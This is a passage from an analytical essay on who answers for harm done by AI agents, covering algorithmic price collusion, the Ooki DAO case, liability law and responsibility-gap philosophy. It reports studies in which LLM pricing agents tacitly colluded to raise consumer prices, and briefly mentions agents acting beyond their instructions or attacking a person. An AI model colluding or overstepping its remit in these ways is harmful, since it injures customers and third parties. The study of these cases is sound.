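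Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about 2.6% of what it had already lost, to settle the case. The SEC (2013) called it the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate stating only that the company had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this wording was an unintentional drafting error, and its order penalised only the company.

So regulators put duties on the firms that every order has to pass through, rather than looking for someone to answer for the whole market. Those firms are easy to identify, must hold a minimum amount of capital, and can stop an order before it reaches anyone else. A broker is therefore much less likely to end up like the manager in the last two rows of the table.

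### Collusion without an agreement

Knight's software malfunctioned, but a pricing program can harm customers while doing exactly what its owner asked. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published experiments with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. Their programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market and could not communicate. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level, at which no firm could gain by changing its own price alone. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds before both gradually raised them again, much as human cartels discipline their members.

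Sceptics doubted that pricing programs would collude in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could exploit them. Language models can set prices without such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention colluding or punishing a rival, yet the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

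Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Agents whose instructions repeated the emphasis on long-run profit charged more than agents whose instructions pointed out that a lower price could sell more, and earned profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, the agent charged substantially more. In a 2026 update of the paper, the main results still held with GPT-5.2. A manager may therefore raise prices for everyone by giving an agent the ordinary business instruction to focus on long-term profit.

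Real competitors may buy their agents from different suppliers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets of four firms using cheap models from four companies. It tested 11 combinations, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds. The product cost 1.00 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and the monopoly price was 2.05. If all four firms charged the monopoly price, each earned 0.20 a round, but a firm that cut its price to 1.50 could earn 0.34 and leave the others with 0.08.

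Despite that temptation, markets run entirely by Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. Gemini markets captured 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets captured none, but only because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. In mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to set the high price, while Claude and DeepSeek agents charged slightly less and earned more. A law that punished whichever firm led prices upwards would often miss the firms that gained most.

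Differences between agents only sometimes protect customers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two agents with long time horizons charged 22% above the competitive price. The markup was 10% when one of the two was short-sighted and 7% when one had less data. With three far-sighted agents it was 36%, but with five it was only 3%. Lee found that mixing agents from different suppliers did not by itself reduce collusion. The results are compatible because Keppo and colleagues mainly varied the agents' time horizons and data, while Lee varied who had made them.

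All of these markets were simulations with simple rules, but there is some evidence from real markets, at least for older software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported in 2024 that profit margins at German petrol stations rose where two local competitors had both adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

Competition law generally requires an agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and European law covers agreements and "concerted practices". Firms that watch one another and separately decide to keep their prices high usually break neither law. If their AI agents do the same, customers could pay cartel prices with nobody liable. Enforcers can still look for a human decision behind the prices. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted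 the sharing of information between competitors. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, warning companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning may encourage companies to inspect their pricing agents, but independent pricing still isn't an agreement.

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to such an instruction. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning lowered DeepSeek agents' prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new seller worked even better. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared a ban in the agents' instructions with outside enforcement. According to Lee's summary, only the enforcement reduced collusion.

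This supports the economists' case for liability, because consequences changed the agents' behaviour more reliably than instructions did. But Garra's simulation applied the damages automatically, whereas a real court would first have to find that somebody had broken the law.

### Ooki DAO: a protocol without an operator

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that runs shared software on a blockchain, usually through votes by people who own its tokens. Its founders may claim that nobody operates the software. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, was an early test of that claim.

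From 2019 the company bZeroX ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. Its administrator keys let it change the code, suspend trading and direct customers' funds. In August 2021 it handed control to the organisation that became Ooki DAO. The software worked as before and continued to collect fees. The CFTC alleged that the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had expected the transfer to put the software beyond the reach of regulators.

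In September 2022 the CFTC (2022) imposed a $250,000 penalty on bZeroX and its two founders and sued the DAO. The agency held the founders personally liable for the DAO's violations because they had voted with their tokens. The law firm Katten pointed out that the agency had relied on an analogy with state laws about the debts of unincorporated associations and cited nothing in its own statute. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented because the precedents came from private lawsuits, whereas only a government can impose these penalties. The founders settled without admitting or denying the findings.

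Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who explained that anyone who appeared might have been treated as a member and become personally liable. On 8 June 2023, Judge William Orrick entered a default judgment. He held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. Its token holders controlled the keys, which gave them control of the software. He ordered the DAO to stop operating and pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. The CFTC said companies hosting the website also had to shut it down.

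The judgment held the group responsible but did not settle which members would have to pay. It is also a weaker precedent than a contested ruling would be, although outside groups did argue against the CFTC's view of the law. The threat of personal liability seems to have worked against accountability here, because it gave the people who could have explained the DAO's decisions good reason to stay silent.

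The keys mattered a great deal to the outcome. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the US Treasury could not impose sanctions on certain programs in Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The court held that these programs were not anyone's property because nobody could change or control them any longer. An AI agent whose owner can still shut it down is more like Ooki's software, but an agent that keeps running after its owner has lost control would be a harder case.

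### Proposals for markets of AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes "sandbox economies", sets of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox's "permeability" is how much it and the outside economy affect each other. A completely sealed sandbox would be useless, so some trouble could always get out. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for a human to supervise, so the paper recommends setting up guardrails in advance. The five-second pause in Chicago was a safeguard of this kind. The paper also calls for laws and technical systems that would let people oversee the agents and verify what they do.

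Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, make a more specific proposal for agents that act inside a person's online account, for example to shop or book travel. An agent could earn a certificate by meeting standards for security, record-keeping and staying within its user's permissions. A platform could not then refuse it merely for being automated. Like Calabresi, Zhang and Xu would assign responsibility to whoever is best placed to control each risk:

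| Party | What it would mainly answer for |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions beyond the permitted scope, privacy breaches, missing logs, misleading claims of compliance |
| Platform | Unfair exclusion of certified agents, careless login or interface security |
| Account holder | Fraudulent instructions, knowingly authorising a malicious agent, overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, failure to update standards after known risks |

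Under these rules, much of the responsibility in the PocketOS case would have moved from PocketOS to Anysphere, because the agent acted beyond its instructions. Railway might also have had to answer for its tokens. Zhang and Xu acknowledge, however, that their economic model does not lead to a single liability rule, and they chose the numbers in their simulations for illustration.

The table works only if people can find the parties in it. Zhang and Xu assume that an agent always acts for an identifiable account holder and that a certified provider stands behind it. Even if there is a technical way to prove an agent's identity, someone like the anonymous operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh could use sites that don't ask for a certificate.

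The parties also need money. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. The size of the bond would depend on its purpose. In the plumbing example, a bond of slightly more than $60,000 would lead the manager to start making the calls, but the shop would need a bond of $200,000 to recover its loss.

Insurers, in turn, must be able to estimate the risk, but they have little history to go on because agents change every few months. Burst pipes in different buildings are mostly independent, so premiums from many customers can pay for the few who suffer a flood. But thousands of firms may run agents on the same model, and one flaw in it could bring claims from all of them in the same week.

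Even identifiable, solvent and fully insured parties could cause another flash crash or settle on cartel prices. Zhang and Xu's table covers what each party does wrong, but in Lee's simulated markets every agent was following an ordinary instruction to make money. A market of AI agents would probably need an operator like the Chicago exchange, which can see the trading as a whole and pause it. That operator could also have a duty to explain why it did or didn't step in.

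## The view that the organisation should answer

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It capsized just outside the harbour, killing 193 people. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep, the officer whose job was to check them had gone to the bridge, and the captain could not see the doors from there. Captains had asked the ferry company for a warning light, but managers had dismissed the idea. An official inquiry found that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

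Prosecutors charged the company and seven people with manslaughter, and the trial collapsed in 1990. Under English law at the time, a company could be guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty, and the prosecution could not prove that of anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit used the case to argue that the company should have answered for its own procedures, as List (2021) recounts in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament later changed the law, and since 2008 British prosecutors have been able to charge a company over a death caused by gross failures in how it organised its work. They must show that senior management played a substantial part in those failures, but they do not have to prove that any one manager was guilty.

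Pettit thinks that a group can sometimes be responsible when nobody in it is, which Rickover denied. If Pettit is right, the insurer itself might be responsible for the refused insurance claim.

### Pettit's conditions for blaming a group

In 2007 Pettit set out three conditions for being responsible, none of which mentions a body or a brain. An agent must face a choice in which it could do something good or bad. It must have access to the relevant evidence and be able to judge which option is better. It must also have enough control to act on that judgement.

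The insurer plausibly meets the first two conditions. It could refuse claims quickly or read them carefully. Its board can pass a resolution that every customer deserves a proper reading, and can ask for the log that shows how long each file gets. Control is harder to establish, because a company acts only through individual people, such as the reviewer who clicked.

Pettit answers by comparing the case to water boiling in a sealed flask. One molecule cracks the flask by hitting a weak spot, but the boiling makes it almost certain that another would have done so soon afterwards if that one had missed. Similarly, one reviewer chose to approve the bad refusal, but the insurer controlled the workload, and if that workload forced a pace of four seconds a file, almost any reviewer would have approved some bad refusals.

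A sceptic could still say that "the insurer decided" is shorthand for what most of its directors thought. Pettit and List reply with the discursive dilemma, a voting problem that legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose a committee of three at the insurer must decide whether to launch the claims system. The members agree that they should launch it if and only if the agents read forms accurately enough and the reviewer can catch the remaining errors.

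| Member | Do the agents read forms accurately enough? | Can the reviewer catch the remaining errors? | Launch the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise wins by two votes to one, but the conclusion loses by the same margin. If the committee votes directly on the launch, it will reject the system even though its minutes record that both conditions are met, so it can't give a consistent reason for its decision. If it votes on the two premises and accepts what follows, it will launch a system that two of its three members think it shouldn't launch.

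A group that wants to hold consistent views and explain them must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. Formal results show that this problem also arises beyond this example. List adds that in extreme cases no member shares the group's view. This is why Pettit says that some groups have minds of their own.

Suppose the committee votes on the premises, launches the system and harms customers. A made an honest mistake about both questions. B and C each made an honest mistake about one and opposed the launch. Blaming each of them for their own error may add up to much less blame than one person would deserve for launching the system on the same evidence.

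The table supports only part of Pettit's case, because a circuit that combines three sensors could produce the same pattern of votes, and nobody would blame the circuit. Pettit also requires a group to be "conversable", meaning that people can put reasons to it and it can respond to them. A company with a complaints process and a compliance department might meet this requirement. One of the two camps in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* holds that only individual humans can be morally responsible. Philosophers in this camp can reply that people also do the responding, and that A, B and C chose the voting rule and could have reopened the question when they saw the result.

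### From companies to AI systems

List counts something as an agent if it has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and acts on both. Companies and states qualify, he argues, because social scientists cannot explain what they do without treating them as agents. Pedestrians who happen to share a street and workers on strike do not qualify, even though the strikers coordinate. By this standard the traders in the flash crash were not a group agent. The insurer's agents serve one company's goal, so they could count as part of the insurer. Agents from several firms that come together for one job and then separate are a more doubtful case, since there may be no group left afterwards to answer for what they did.

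List extends the argument to AI by treating companies as a special case of AI, with people in place of electronic hardware. If a company can be responsible, then in principle an AI system that can make moral judgements, has the relevant information and controls its choices can be responsible too. List did not think any system in 2021 met these conditions.

He also notes that a company's members make up the company, while the designers of an AI system only cause it to exist. List compares designers to parents, who do not normally answer for what their adult children do. The comparison understates the designers' control, because parents cannot retrain an adult child overnight or switch one off. But in List's view, people cannot escape responsibility for their own part by pointing to the group or the machine, whether they carried out the action, authorised it or designed the system that led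 to it. In the refused claim, those people would be the reviewer, the head of claims and whoever built the queue.

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take over full responsibility. Money or insurance would back the arrangement. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring responsibility to a group fills a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible. If the insurer signs a promise to answer for its agents, that settles who pays, but whether the insurer deserves blame still depends on what it did.

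### The legal tools

Courts have ways to make organisations pay without settling any of this philosophy.

| Legal tool | Who pays | The refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employer, for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work | The insurer answers for a reviewer who carelessly approved the refusal |
| Negligence in supervision | A company that was itself careless in organising or overseeing the work | The insurer answers for letting one person approve 300 refusals in 20 minutes |
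| Strict product liability | The manufacturer of a defective product, even if it took every care | The document agent's maker answers for the misread date, if the law covers this type of loss |
| Joint and several liability | Any one of several liable parties, for the whole loss | If the insurer and the maker are both liable, the customer can collect everything from the insurer, which must then pursue the maker |

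The customer could probably ignore all four tools and sue on the insurance contract. The tools matter more to people who have no contract with whoever harmed them, or whose contract caps what they can recover.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents because it depends on someone else having done wrong. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most countries only a legal person, such as a human or a company, can owe duties or pay damages, and an AI agent is not one. If the reviewer was careful and only the document agent erred, there may be no wrong for which the insurer is vicariously liable. A referee quoted by List suggests that a court could ask whether the agent behaved unreasonably by an objective standard while advancing the insurer's business, and if so hold the insurer liable.

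A German court reached a similar result more directly in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026). Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check for themselves. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", so it did not need to decide whether the model had done anything wrong. American patients are also suing health insurers over care they say AI systems wrongly denied, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

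### New law in Europe and California

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when one seems likely but the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove it. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them, and a contract cannot remove any of these rights.

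Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they did not use professionally. The customer whose claim was refused could not have used the directive, because it does not cover financial loss on its own. Nor could PocketOS, because PocketOS is a company and its database was a business one.

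California took a different approach with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 and now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The worry, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, was that defendants can sometimes escape liability by showing that an independent force broke the chain of cause and effect, and no statute settled whether an autonomous AI counts as such a force.

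AB 316 removes only that argument. The law firm Baker Botts points out that it does not create strict liability, so the injured person must still prove that the system caused the harm and that the harm was foreseeable. Defendants may also present evidence that somebody else was at fault. If the insurer's customer sued in California, the insurer could not blame the document agent, but it could blame the company that made the agent. That company could then blame the insurer for its four-second reviews.

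Companies that train the underlying models are the hardest to hold liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published by Just Security in December, finds that gaps in liability for AI agents remain, "especially for AI model developers." An injured person usually has no contract with the developer, which may not have known about the use that caused the harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold developers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. Injured people would then have to prove negligence, and there is little agreement on what reasonable care in building a model involves.

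Criminal law may not help. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned in the article that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The Trump administration has nonetheless argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for not reasonably restricting how well their models can hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would make developers liable for harm their models did even if they had taken reasonable care.

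### Supply chains

The view that "the organisation" should answer gives little guidance when several organisations are involved. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) found that companies that sell AI agents mostly get their models from other companies. In work on such supply chains, summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can foresee along the chain. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot predict most of its uses, and the companies and customers at the other end of the chain see what goes wrong but usually cannot change the design.

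In the case of the refused claim, the model's developer did not know that this insurer's forms put the day before the month. The company that built the document agent around the model might have known this, but it did not know that the fraud agent would treat each date as correct. The insurer could have found out both facts, but it had no access to information about how the model had learned to read dates.

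Faults also pass along these chains unnoticed. If a bank builds a biased facial recognition service into an app, it may first hear of the bias from customers and then be unable to trace the cause. Large providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, appear at several points in many chains and can impose standard terms that disclaim responsibility. Cobbe, Veale and Singh want responsibility to reflect what each company controls, and more openness about who supplies what, but they do not settle how to divide responsibility. Gilbert + Tobin replies that companies would struggle to negotiate separate contracts for a chain that can change with every request.

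The problem is worse when agents choose other agents. Srinivasan (2026), a law graduate writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, imagines that company X's agent passes a task to company Y's, which calls company Z's. American law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts before selling the product, but here a program chose them during the job. Srinivasan says that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies is barred from blaming the AI. The statute's text seems to bar all three, though it leaves them free to blame one another. Without a record of what passed between the agents, a court would have little basis for choosing between the companies.

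Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is less worried and argues that AI mostly fits traditional liability law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he thinks AI raises distinctive problems only in complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. That is a fair answer to claims that negligence law cannot handle AI at all. But a chain of agents from three companies is presumably a complex system, so it falls within his exception.

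### Whom a penalty reaches

A company cannot be imprisoned, and a fine may not affect the people who chose the risk. Shareholders pay it, or customers do through higher prices, while the manager who set the pace of the claims queue may have collected a bonus and left. When Knight Capital's trading software failed, the regulator penalised only the company.

Defenders of corporate responsibility mostly reply that it supplements individual responsibility. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to cheating on diesel emissions tests and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, and American courts also sent two of its employees to prison. The personal duties of senior managers in British finance serve a similar purpose. This reply works well for Volkswagen, where particular people had knowingly deceived regulators, but less well for the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where so many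 people had each been a little careless that, realistically, almost nobody would be punished if the company were not.

Besides fining a company, regulators can restrict its operating permissions, a sanction List mentions. Until the insurer fixed the queue, a regulator could bar it from using its agents to refuse claims. That would undo the plan the managers had been rewarded for, whoever they were.

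### Who acts first

When several companies share liability, each may wait for another to prevent the harm. Joint and several liability, under which any of them might have to pay for everything, helps the injured person, who needs to find only one company with money. It does less to prevent harm, because a company that pays the whole amount can normally recover the others' shares. Each company therefore still expects to bear only its own share, like the ten firms in the plumbing example.

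A better reply is to decide in advance which company is presumed responsible. Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the orchestrator bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. That developer is well placed to limit which agents the orchestrator may hire and to keep records of what the orchestrator told them. Srinivasan would also require a log at every handoff and a verifiable identity for every agent, so that the developer could prove that another company was at fault.

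British law on self-driving cars already works roughly like this. The think tank interface describes how the Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. The Act requires each self-driving system to have an authorised company that answers for how it drives. This is close to having a named accountable person, except that a company is named instead. Such an arrangement is easier for a car, whose maker chooses the parts before the sale, than for an orchestrator that picks its agents during the job.

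### Making an AI agent a legal person

There may also be no organisation to hold responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. It keeps running after its owner dies, and years later it harms someone. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose that the law could treat such an agent as a person so that it can answer for the harm. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate, so an agent could be sued without having a vote and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

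Their precedent is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, so the law lets the injured party sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if no owner comes forward to pay, sell it. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software. This requires what Leibo and colleagues call addressability, a stable identity through which people can find the agent and impose consequences on it.

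The main objection is that personhood would protect the companies that make and run the agents. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". That year, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars warned that companies could use such persons to shield themselves from liability. The insurer could then register its document agent as a person, give it $1,000, and tell the customer to claim compensation from that money. Utah and Idaho have since passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

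Leibo and colleagues mainly have in mind agents that have no owner or no identifiable one. Suing a ship also does not normally stop anyone from suing its owner, so the law could add the agent as a defendant without releasing the people and companies behind it from liability. Even then, a rule for agents with untraceable owners would give owners a reason to become untraceable, unless agents had to have a registered owner before they could hold money.

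The analogy is also weakened by the fact that a ship is valuable and exists in one place, whereas an agent may own almost nothing and can be copied before a court acts. Nobody could identify the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, which is roughly the situation the proposal addresses. A court could have ordered the agent's hosting company to shut it down, but Shambaugh would have received compensation only if the agent had money to seize.

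## Whether responsibility gaps exist, and which decision procedures create them

If some human or company were always responsible for what an AI agent did, nobody would need to make AI agents legal persons. Philosophers have disputed since 2004 whether someone always is responsible. Logicians have more recently taken up the narrower question of which ways of making a joint decision can leave nobody responsible for the result, and they can answer it with proofs.

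### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argues that machines with fixed behaviour raise no special problem. The operator can learn from the operating manual what the machine will do, so control, and with it responsibility, passes from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be at fault. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

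Suppose instead that the vehicle steers itself and learns which kinds of ground it can cross, and then falls into a hole. The technician gave no command. The programmer can truthfully say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias thinks that similar things will happen on Earth, for example when a robot pet discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. His argument has roughly these premises:

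- Responsibility for a harm requires knowledge and control.
- The people who make and run a learning machine lack both for some of what it does.
- The machine is not responsible either. (Matthias largely takes this for granted.)
- Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

He concludes that the resulting gap will keep growing and threatens both morality and the law. He allows, however, that a manufacturer could be at fault for selling a learning machine without warning buyers of the dangers.

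Matthias also considers having a human check the machine's work. One of his examples is a program that looks for cancer cells in places where no experienced pathologist is available. He replies that if every such program could have its own expert, nobody would need the program. The insurer in the refused claim has a similar problem. It bought agents so that people would not have to read every form, and a reviewer who read each one properly would undo much of the saving.

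Most of the machines in Matthias's examples learn while in use, whereas many of today's AI agents run on models that have finished training. His argument still has some force for these agents, because he also points out that people cannot read what a neural network has learned directly from the network and can only test how it behaves.

### What the critics deny

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), denies that technology creates a gap. He mainly rejects the narrow view of responsibility in Matthias's first premise. Holding people responsible can also mean expecting them to put things right and do better next time, and they can do that whether or not they controlled the machine.

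Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist but doubts that they matter. In his example, an engineer builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer couldn't have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do, but most people would still blame the engineer for not trying. A machine's unpredictability therefore doesn't excuse carelessness, let alone malice. A gap can arise only when everybody took proper care and the machine did harm anyway, and Königs challenges believers in gaps to say more precisely when that happens.

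Königs argues that responsibility gaps would still leave people with reasons to prevent harm, because anyone who is careless still faces blame, claims for damages and punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are among those who worry that gaps would remove these reasons. Königs adds that it might be fair to make people pay for damage even when they are blameless.

The reply works well for the lone engineer. But Königs deliberately keeps the problem of many hands out of the example by having one person design, build and operate the vehicle. When several companies are involved, it is harder to say what proper care would have been. For example, the developer of the insurer's document agent did not test it on forms that put the day before the month. If there is no accepted standard for such testing, Königs's distinction between careful and careless people does little to settle whether the developer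 was careless.

Champagne objects in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about what "gap" means, since Königs had already said that if it means a case in which it would be appropriate to hold someone responsible, he would conclude that there are no gaps.

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) attacks the first premise most directly. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to just drive on. The parents can fairly ask what happened, and the driver owes them an answer, even if it is only that he took care and is terribly sorry. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it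 and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even without fault or foresight.

With AI, this produces too many responsible people instead of too few. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, and the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are any testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed. Nobody can realistically question them all, and picking a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

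Kiener suggests a way to fill responsibility gaps that bears on the case for a named accountable person. Someone who already owes an answer can step forward and take responsibility, which gives everybody else permission to direct their questions to that person. A senior manager who accepts a post, with its pay and powers, arguably does this in advance, but a reviewer whom the company names after a scandal does not. The person who steps forward takes on only a duty to answer, and Kiener leaves it to the investigation to show whether anyone deserves blame. His standard for an answer is also low, since "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough. That answer would not tell the insurer's customer why anyone believed that the pipe burst in May.

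Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that AI has not created a new kind of gap. If AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, we should treat them like other responsible groups, such as companies. If they are not, only the people around them can bear it, and the difficulty is the old problem of many hands. He thinks AI does add new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training, and a much larger number of systems. If he is right, Königs set aside the most important part of the problem.

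Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, rejects the assumption that a gap is always bad. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. A hospital with one ventilator and two dying patients, for example, cannot choose well. Danaher argues that autonomous machines can sometimes usefully relieve people of the burden of such choices. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* favours what Danaher calls responsibilisation, in which people accept that the decision is theirs and live with the consequences. The paper extends this to doctors who have to rely on a system whose reasoning they can't check. Danaher's argument covers only tragic choices. The refused claim was not one, since the customer was owed the money and paying it would have wronged nobody.

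### Who could have prevented the harm

Logicians avoid much of this dispute by choosing one definition and working out its consequences. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses counterfactual responsibility, under which an agent is responsible for a harm if it happened and the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. When agents act in turn, each knows what the earlier ones did, so the action only has to prevent the harm whatever the later ones do.

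A person can be counterfactually responsible without deserving blame. Naumov's uncle once braked for a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind and broke his neck, though he recovered. If the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, its driver could not have avoided the collision, but the uncle could have by driving on. The uncle is therefore the only person counterfactually responsible, even though he was trying to obey the law.

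The simplest examples involve two factories, A and B, beside a river. In Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), it takes 15 kg of a pollutant to kill the fish. Both factories dump all they have at the same time, and the fish die.

| Pollutant at A | Pollutant at B | Who could have guaranteed that the fish lived |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A only |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A, and also B |
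| 20 kg | 20 kg | Nobody |

If each factory has 10 kg, each could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and consider it a defect because each factory can blame the other. If each has 20 kg, neither could have saved the fish alone, so there is a responsibility gap. The factories did the same thing in both cases, except that the amounts differed.

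### Changing the order of moves

Suppose Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition as a team. The rules require a woman and a man from each team to appear at the opening ceremony in the same colour. Each dancer has a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, turn up in three different colours, and are disqualified. None of them could have ensured a match, because none knew what the others would wear.

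The result changes if they choose one after another and can see the earlier choices:

| Order of choosing | Who is responsible if the team is disqualified |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

When Ann goes first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. When she goes last, the men can't be sure of matching a costume she hasn't chosen yet, but she can always match one of theirs, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

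The insurer's reviewer is in Ann's position, because the reviewer acts last and can reject any refusal. The head of claims could have decided not to launch the agents, but that would not have guaranteed payment, since a human might have misread the date too. So the reviewer is the only person who had a sure way to prevent the wrongful refusal. (The fraud agent could perhaps have prevented it as well, but Jiang and Naumov would for now pass an AI agent's responsibility to its owner or manufacturer.) A company can therefore decide who will be counterfactually responsible just by deciding who acts last, even if it doesn't give that person time to read the file.

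### When two approvals leave nobody responsible

Reordering doesn't always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can escape execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse and DNA later proves the prisoner innocent, neither is counterfactually responsible for the execution. The board could not have prevented it, because the governor might still have refused, and the governor could not have prevented it once the board had refused.

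In practice the board decides first. If the board supports clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible. But if the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it, and there is still a gap. Letting the governor go first would only move the gap to cases where the governor refuses.

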